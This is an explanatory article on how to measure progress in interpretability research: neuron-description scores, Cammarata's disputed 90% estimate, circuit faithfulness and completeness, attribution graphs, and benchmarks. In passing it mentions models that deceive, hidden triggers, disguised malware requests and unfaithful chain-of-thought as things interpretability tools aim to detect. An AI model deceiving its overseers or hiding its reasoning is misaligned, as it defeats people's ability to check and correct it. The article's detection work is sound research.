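Researchers could get better evidence by listing the concepts that matter for safety before training any dictionaries, then recording the dictionary size at which each one appears. The argument would be much stronger if these concepts appeared at smaller sizes than equally rare concepts. Researchers could also replace a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and check whether it deceives, refuses or writes insecure code as before. If it does, the reconstruction error probably contains little that matters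 for those behaviours, however much the average loss changes.

Researchers may also be able to change the order in which features appear. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a feature's appearance depends on how common the concept was in the model's training data or in the dictionary's, because the two datasets were so similar. If the dictionary's data matters, training it on more text about weapons or deception should make those features appear earlier at little cost. That would help with known dangers, but not with a trigger that nobody has thought to look for.

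## Counting the neurons that can be explained

Coverage is easier to measure for neurons than for features. Researchers can study neurons without training a dictionary, and anyone with a model's weights can count them, whereas the total number of features is unknown. In 2023 OpenAI researchers found that at most 1.7% of one model's neurons were interpretable. In October 2026 a researcher at Goodfire estimated that about 90% of another model's neurons have one main function. The neurons were counted differently and the two figures measure different things, so they do not show how much coverage has improved.

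### How researchers score a description

The usual method comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2023. GPT-4 takes passages that activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and generates a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model given only this description then predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 when the predictions are unrelated to the real values.

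Suppose a neuron fires on two words of the phrase "The old ferry left harbour", and GPT-4 has proposed two descriptions.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "words for boats" | Predicted from "words to do with the sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ferry | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| harbour | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The explanation "words for boats" scores 0.79 because it misses "harbour". "Words to do with the sea" scores 0.97 rather than 1 only because it predicts the same activation for both words.

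A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple function, that GPT-4 described it poorly, or that the predicting model applied a good description badly. A model that writes better descriptions can therefore raise the score of a neuron that hasn't changed. The choice of passages also affects the score. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so random passages contain few activations to predict. Passages chosen for their strong activations leave out the weak ones, which are often harder to describe.

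Bills and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). According to Cammarata, who started the project, about 1.7% of them were interpretable by its most generous measure. That is roughly 5,200 neurons. Neurons in the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied the same year looked no more interpretable. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

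Neuron descriptions have since become easy enough to generate that researchers have produced one for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On an automated quality measure, these averaged 0.61, slightly above the 0.55 for descriptions written by people. Many of the generated descriptions could still be bad, since 0.61 is only an average.

### Cammarata's estimate of 90%

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay disputing superposition, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

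A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In older models such as GPT-2, an activation is either positive or close to zero, so a neuron effectively has one pole. In most recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation changes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one. Since different inputs can produce the two signs, and the signs have opposite effects, it is reasonable to examine them separately.

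Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, up to 20% of neurons could have at least one such pole. A neuron with one job at each pole also counts as two successes, although someone looking for neurons with only one job would count it as a failure.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If the estimate is right, the remaining few percent still amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles that are not understood. The estimate is also based on samples and covers what researchers could explain. They have not yet written and tested an explanation for each of the other poles.

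Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on where the auditor sets thresholds, particularly for weak activations. One neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and on steam engines of the period. An auditor who looks only at strong activations will find a single subject, but an auditor who includes weak activations has to decide whether steam engines belong to that subject. Cammarata says that in small samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he kept one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

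The tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it used only the text before the activation.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports less favourable results for several language models. Even neurons closely tied to one concept consistently responded to others. However, each concept tended to produce activations in its own range, with little overlap. If one concept produces a neuron's strongest activations, a high threshold would exclude the other concepts and make the neuron appear to respond to only that one. The two accounts may therefore disagree mainly about which activations to count, and less about how neurons behave.

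### The case against superposition

Cammarata argues more broadly that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the idea that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have too few. Much of his case concerns InceptionV1, the image model studied in *Zoom In*, a paper he co-wrote. When he and his colleagues first studied the model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He now attributes this to flaws in the architecture that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that exaggerated the problem.

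To test this, he retrained the model with later architectural improvements but kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, so that one car neuron responded to several kinds of car that had separate neurons in a larger version. This counts against the explanation that unrelated concepts share a neuron because there are too few neurons, which predicts the most mixing in the smallest versions.

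The retraining is some of the best evidence in the essay because it changes the architecture but not the size or data. But it concerns an image model, and a language model may have to represent far more rare and unrelated facts. Elhage and colleagues also showed in toy networks that superposition can occur when features are sparse. Cammarata's results make it less likely that superposition explains InceptionV1, but they don't rule it out in language models.

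Cammarata also reinterprets two famous examples from *Zoom In*. In the first, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog-detecting neurons, as if the network were storing it for later use. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind. The second is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The original team had ruled out a shared feature, so his interpretation depends on whether the V shape passes the same tests.

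Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting additional, related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These inputs might look unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but watching it develop would show the connection. This explanation makes polysemantic neurons less mysterious, but it also loosens what counts as "one job", because a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two subjects.

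### Removing weak activations and predicting strong ones

Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers asked whether individual neurons matter by themselves, whether each has only a few roles, and whether a short description can predict a neuron's behaviour.

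In their first experiment, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, separately for every token, and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A neuron therefore affects the rest of the model mostly when it is strongly active. They put the important range above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activations and below the 3rd.

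They describe the effect on the model's capabilities as modest, but a 2.9% rise in loss may matter more than it appears. On the invented loss curve used above to convert reconstruction error into compute, that rise would make a model perform like one trained with about a quarter of its compute. The real curve for this model could give a much smaller or larger drop in equivalent compute.

To find a neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their effect. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The method groups activations by how the model uses them, so it relies less on a person's judgment of whether two texts are related.

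AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it was strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a replacement could restore.
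- A model wrote new text from the description, and the neuron fired more strongly on it than on anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the weakest evidence of the three, because random text is easy to rule out. A description as vague as "places in the American West" would separate most Colorado passages from a random sample of the web, but it would do much worse if the other passages were about Utah. Writing text that strongly activates the neuron is harder, but it only tests whether the description identifies one thing the neuron responds to, not what else might activate it.

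The 73% figure is more informative because it measures an effect on the model. However, it is a share of the damage that could be restored, which may be less than the total. If only 80% of the damage could be restored, for instance, the predictions would recover 58% of the total. The test also covers only strong activations, where descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

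### Reading a neuron by what it adds

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have the same effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires in prompts about password cracking and in prompts about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the tool John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. The neuron's automated description covers when it fires and does not mention John.

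In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Without this consistency, researchers would have to work out how each layer represents things before comparing a neuron in layer 5 with one in layer 20.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so no single neuron stores the fact. But these neurons generally represented related concepts, which suggests that people can interpret them individually.

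These results support Cammarata's view that researchers gave up on neurons too early, but they do not confirm his 90% figure. Shone and Dunlap counted cases in which neurons were active, so a frequently active neuron can be counted many times. Their measure also counts the John neuron as a success, whereas a count of neurons with one kind of input would not. Which measure is right depends on the purpose. The description "adds John" works well for predicting what the neuron will do to the output, but predicting when it will do so requires knowing about both the password tool and the Gospels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used neurons for safety tasks such as detecting harmful text.

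### What critics dispute

Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed Cammarata's essay as hardly more than a hunch and said it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reported his criticisms along with objections from two other researchers. The November study partly addresses the first criticism, since it gives a method and numbers that others can check. It does less to address the second, because a list of readable neurons does not explain how a model reasons.

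Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. The subheading of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) gives a sharper version of the objection, that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. There is a good case for Nanda's view, since dictionaries had already given researchers millions of features with plausible labels, and the hard part was still working out how they interact. But neurons are part of the model itself, so studying them avoids the reconstruction error that limits dictionaries.

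Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He also thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and the 90% estimate could both be right, because labelling a neuron is only a small part of explaining what it does.

Researchers could label nearly every neuron in a model well and still leave almost all the possible interactions between neurons unexamined. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, and a neuron can influence neurons in any later layer, which gives about 100 billion pairs. If researchers knew the main function of every neuron and understood its 20 most important connections, they would have explained about 0.009% of the pairs. Hilton arrived at 0.01% by a different method,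 and most of the pairs probably matter very little.

Newsroom America also reported Cammarata's reply that some people had taken his claims too far and that the news was not a full solution. He agreed that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If many computations depend on combinations, researchers could label every neuron correctly and still miss those computations.

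Another objection concerns the text that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that explanations are most valuable when a model is given something new. It lists text that should be harder to explain than ordinary documents, including nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and sequences whose rules the model has to infer from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Accuracy against random text cannot show whether an explanation meets that standard, because the judge already reads the passage and predicts a neuron's behaviour rather than the model's.

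### More neurons per token in larger models

The 2.9% result came from one model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The study capped the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than fixing the share of neurons to keep, and found the smallest share that stayed within the cap.

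In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.33 million, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
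|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100x | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5x |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23x | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1x |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7x | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3x |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4x | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4x |

The number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters in every family. Factors other than size also matter, since the smallest Granite model needs more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. The fixed percentage may also be slightly unfair to larger models, because they start with a lower loss and 2.9% therefore allows them a smaller absolute increase.

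For someone trying to follow a model's computation, the number of neurons matters more than the share. At one description per second, a person would need about four hours to read the descriptions of the neurons that matter for a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and about 79 hours in the largest. Automated tools can process descriptions much faster, and many of the same neurons will matter again for the next token, but the work still increases with model size.

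Having more active neurons doesn't make any one of them harder to understand. The study's title disputes Cammarata's, but its results are about how many neurons a model uses and don't test his 90% figure, which is about what each neuron does. inneratom-ai says a separate labelling study will test that figure.

The study also recounted the neurons in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. In each layer of that model, a shared expert processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses, and their test left the shared expert untouched. Counting its neurons as kept raises the share from 7.8% to about 18%. When all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to stay within the 2.9% limit. The model is still sparser than the dense Gemma models, but the difference is smaller than under the original count.

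Expert routing also complicates any claim about how specialised neurons are. Suppose a router sends one expert only text from recipes. Every neuron in that expert will appear to specialise in cooking, including one that would respond just as strongly to chemistry if it received any. That neuron is specialised in practice only because of the router, so an explanation of the model has to include what the router does.

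inneratom-ai checked this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar items together. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's, so much of their apparent clarity came from the sorting. The study did not run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so routing may matter less there. The caveat also does not apply to the 90% estimate, since Qwen3-32B is a dense model.

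### Why 1.7% and 90% do not form a trend

The figures that people quote in this debate have different units and different conditions for success. Plotting 1.7% for 2023 and 90% for 2026 would therefore wrongly suggest that researchers had explained almost all of a model's neurons in three years.

| Figure | What it counts | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (Bills and colleagues) | Neurons in GPT-2 XL | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure |
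| About 90% (Cammarata) | Poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job |
| 95% (Tigges and colleagues) | Judgements about passages | Correctly separates activating passages from random text |
| About 1% or fewer (Shone and Dunlap) | Sampled cases | Neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once |
| Under 0.01% (Hilton) | Inner workings of top models | Researchers understand them |

The same neuron can pass Cammarata's test and do badly on a prediction score. Suppose that in a 20-token passage, a neuron activates at 8 on "Titanic", 4 on eight words about other voyages, and 0 on the other 11 tokens. An auditor would probably say it has one main job with related offshoots. But a model given only the description "mentions of the Titanic" would predict activity on one token and none on the rest. Its predictions would score 0.58, which corresponds to explaining about a third of the variation in the neuron's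 activations.

The models studied and the describers also changed between 2023 and 2026. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and has an older kind of neuron, so part of the rise may be real if newer architectures produce clearer neurons, as seems to have happened in InceptionV1. The describers improved too. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions from a set of examples, whereas the agents Tigges and colleagues used could run experiments and revise their ideas.

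Researchers could separate these effects by using the same agents, units and pass mark on both models. If most GPT-2 XL neurons then had one main function, better tools and looser criteria would account for most of the rise. If few did, the models themselves would have become easier to interpret. The comparison would take little compute, since GPT-2 XL is public and small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card.

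## Counting the behaviours that can be explained

To explain a behaviour, researchers have to find the circuit that produces it and show that the model relies on that circuit, so labelling neurons is not enough. The best-known success rate comes from Anthropic researchers, who reported in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is not the share of the model's behaviour they could explain, because they chose the prompts and nobody has a list of all its behaviours.

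### How researchers find and test a circuit

Researchers mostly use two kinds of experiment to find the components that matter for a behaviour. Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different prompt, as in the Chinchilla study of multiple-choice questions. Ablation removes the component's activation, as in the baselines for loss recovered. If either changes the answer, the component probably matters, and researchers can look for the earlier components that feed into it.

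Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well the remaining parts do the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sets three tests. In these tests, *F* is a measure of performance, *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit and *K* is any set of the circuit's components.

- A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, so that F(C) is close to F(M).
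- It is complete if the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same components, so that F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every *K*.
- It is minimal if every component contributes. For each one, there must be some *K* such that removing the component as well as *K* noticeably changes the circuit's performance.

Completeness matters because models often have redundant components. Suppose two separate circuits can each produce the right answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Removing that circuit from both the explanation and the model exposes the mistake, because the explanation is then empty while the model still answers correctly.

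### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences in which one of two named people hands something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". The model scored the correct name above the other in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The average difference between the two scores was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The researchers used this average difference as *F*.

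Working backwards from the output, they found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven groups. Together the heads follow a simple method: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. "Duplicate token" heads detect that "John" has already appeared. "S-inhibition" heads use this to direct attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

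When the researchers removed all the name mover heads, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Someone who relied on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Another group of heads lowers the correct answer's score, and the researchers could only speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes.

The circuit reached 87% of the model's score difference, and every head contributed at least 1%. The circuit did worse on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads revealed little difference between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst case found subsets whose removal left the two up to 3.09 apart, which is coincidentally also 87% of the original difference.

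They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer. Its score difference was within 0.1 of the model's, or about 97% of it. By faithfulness alone, this circuit would be the better explanation, but removing random subsets of it quickly showed that it was incomplete. A single faithfulness percentage is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour has been explained.

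The researchers' account did correctly predict a weakness. If the model detects repeated names, a second mention of Mary, the correct answer, should cause errors. Adding that mention raised the share of sentences in which the model favoured the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

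The explanation does not cover why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do or what the MLPs contribute, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is removed. It also covers only the choice between two names. The ablations preserved the sentence structure, which carries much of the information that a name should come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task as 79.7%, well below the earlier figure of 99.3%, perhaps because it counts the model's top choice among all tokens, not just the two names.

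### Attribution graphs

The indirect-object circuit covers one behaviour across many sentences. An attribution graph covers only one output token on one prompt, but researchers can make one for any prompt without first guessing what the circuit looks like. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a "replacement model" built from features that people can try to label. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easiest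 tokens. The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the test model.

The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original model, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and fix the attention patterns at the original model's values. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the error nodes guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

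The graph then shows how much each active feature, prompt token and error node contributes to later features and to the output. A contribution is the source's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, and a feature's total input is the sum of the contributions to it. If a feature for saying "Austin" receives 2.0 from features for Texas, 1.5 from features for saying a capital, and 0.5 from error nodes, then known features supply 3.5 of the 4.0, or 88%. The rest comes from error nodes and can't be traced further back.

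Ameisen and colleagues average such shares over the whole graph, giving more weight to influential nodes, and call the result a completeness score. Unlike the completeness test for the GPT-2 circuit, it doesn't require removing anything. One example graph scored 0.80, and 0.61 on a stricter version that counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune the nodes with the least influence on the output. The following example shows the effect of pruning on the graph for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym.

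| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The easiest graph to read leaves out the most. Researchers simplify it further by grouping similar nodes by hand. They then suppress or strengthen these groups in the original model to check whether the model responds as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step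 route is only part of the explanation.

Predictions of exact answers are less reliable. Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the answer was 91. In the 18-layer model, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

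### Why most prompts gave little insight

Lindsey and colleagues say their figure of "about a quarter" is hard to make precise. They warn that their published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The failed cases are at least as informative, because they show which kinds of behaviour the method misses.

One cause of failure is that the method fixes the attention patterns. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that features for a correct option were active on "B", but not how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. For questions like this, the graph can reveal less than the older Chinchilla study, which traced the attention heads that select the letter. Researchers have since worked on the problem, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools,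 announced circuit tracing with attention in April 2026.

Error nodes also prevent some behaviours from being explained. Haiku refused a request for malware even though the request was disguised with misspellings and odd capital letters. The researchers could not trace why it refused, because almost every node on the disguised words was an error node. Safety teams most need the method for studying attacks, but it may be least useful there because attackers often use unusual text.

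A behaviour can also depend on features being inactive. By default, Haiku declines to answer questions, and features for familiar names suppress this default. The graph shows only active features, so the researchers had to compare a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin to find the inactive ones. When they activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

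### Circuits without a dictionary

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through a model's own neurons, which avoids reconstruction error in the MLPs. On a grammar task in which Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are", about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons almost eliminated the model's ability to choose correctly.

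Anthropic had found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. Arora and colleagues object that Anthropic chose neurons by how active they were rather than by how much they affected the answer. When they selected neurons by estimated effect, they found circuits about as small as those made from dictionary features. This weakens the case for training a compute-intensive dictionary before tracing circuits, although their main comparison used sparse autoencoders, not Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders.

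A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read. When the researchers also had to select the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. On the Dallas question, their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups matching the ones found in Haiku, and changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. The other 234 neurons also had high scores for their effect on the answer, but the researchers left them out of the published account of the circuit.

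OpenAI tried building models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

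The circuit for closing a quotation has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. A second circuit averages a signal over all the earlier text to measure how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

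Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the evidence to single weights. People can state the meaning of a substantial fraction of these weights, far more than in ordinary models. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think it is infeasible to fully explain frontier models this way. An early attempt to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one worked on two simple tasks.

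### Longer reasoning and larger models

Work in 2026 extended circuit tracing to new settings, mostly in small steps. *ADAG* (2026), from Transluce, automatically groups and describes neurons. It covers the capitals task and harmful medical advice in Llama 3.1 8B, and repeats the analysis on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to questions about images. Computing one graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

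Two studies address written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected tokens and combines them into a graph for each sentence to find reasoning that does not match the model's internal computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each written step depends on earlier ones, and tests its method with four reasoning models on five datasets. The method treats the steps as units of text, so it can show that step nine depends on step four, but not how the model got from one to the other.

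None of these studies traces an agent through a long task, such as finding a bug, editing several files and running tests. An attribution graph explains a single token, and such a task can involve many thousands of them.

### What counts as a behaviour

The fraction of behaviours explained has no agreed denominator. The Dallas question could count as one behaviour, as one of 50 questions about American states, or as part of a general ability to combine two facts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, found the intermediate step on 97 of 100 questions about capitals, which could count as 97 explained prompts or as one explained behaviour. The result also shows only that a group of features for the state or country appeared, which is a much lower standard than finding a complete and faithful circuit.

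Researchers choose prompts that they expect to work. Studies of Haiku, Llama and Gemma all trace the capitals question, so counting published explanations would count the same behaviour several times. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents evidence only from short factual prompts on a model with 2 billion parameters, and makes no claims about long reasoning. These choices are sensible when developing a method, but they produce higher success rates than ordinary use would.

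In an invented example, a method explains half of the short factual prompts it is given, a tenth of those that depend on attention, and none of the long tasks. The table shows how many prompts it would explain in each of three sets of 100.

| Kind of prompt | Share explained | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts | 50% | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Questions that depend on attention | 10% | 20 | 40 | 30 |
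| Long tasks | 0% | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| **Total explained** | | **42%** | **24%** | **8%** |

The method is the same in every column. Suppose it improves and explains 70% of short facts and 20% of the attention questions. On set A, a researcher would report that the share explained rose from 42% to 60%. But if people's use of models has shifted from set B to set C in the meantime, the share explained falls from 24% to 13%, even though the method is better on two kinds of prompt and no worse on the rest.

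Researchers could get a more useful figure by drawing prompts at random from real use, setting the standard for success in advance and publishing the failures. They would need one fixed set of prompts to measure the method's progress, and a new set each year to measure coverage of what models currently do. Anthropic's figure of a quarter came from neither kind of sample, so it cannot be the starting point of a trend.

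### The human time per explanation

Explanations now take less time to produce, but they have also become narrower. Wang and colleagues do not report how many hours they spent on GPT-2 small. The closest early figure is Nanda's statement that the Chinchilla work took many months.

| Work | What was explained | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2023 | Part of one skill, over many questions | Many months |
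| Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025 | One prompt | A few hours |
| Weight-sparse models, November 2025 | One simple task in a model built to be readable | About a day |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2026 | One prompt, grouping of features only | Almost none |

The estimate for Haiku comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) and applies even to prompts of tens of words. For the last row, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe and group the features, which they say can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. The automated version cost 3 to 61 cents, depending on the graph's size. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, its groups were about as easy to interpret as the human ones.

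These savings make much larger studies affordable. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token answer at one to two hours each would take one person five to ten years of full-time work. At 3 to 61 cents per token, the same step would cost $300 to $6,100. The real cost would be higher, since longer prompts produce larger graphs, and someone still has to compute the graphs, test them and work out their combined meaning.

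Human judgement is still scarce. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for short Wikipedia passages, used another model to pick the ten most interesting, and found two of those worth presenting. They were looking for surprises, so these figures are not a success rate. On arithmetic, the automated labels were too coarse to reveal structure researchers already knew about.

Testing automated explainers on well-known circuits would not settle how good they are, because an agent that "finds" such a circuit may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the indirect-object circuit, including its types of heads, apparently from memory, though GPT-5 wrongly credited the discovery to Anthropic. A convincing test needs a behaviour whose explanation nobody has published.

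## Checking progress with shared benchmarks and control experiments

Researchers usually choose the tasks for testing a new interpretability method and the methods to compare it with. Shared benchmarks remove much of that choice. The three main ones, AxBench, SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), appeared between January and April 2025. Their results show some improvement in methods for finding circuits, but dictionaries often did worse than much simpler techniques. None of the three benchmarks tracks frontier models from year to year.

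### What a yardstick needs

A benchmark can show progress over time only if its tasks stay the same. It must also score methods against something independent of them, either a known answer, such as a circuit that researchers built into a model, or a result that people want for other reasons, such as catching harmful requests. Comparing a complicated method with a simple baseline shows whether the complexity was necessary. To compare interpretability with the growth of AI, researchers need results on models of several sizes and dates, because better scores on one old model show only that the tools have improved.

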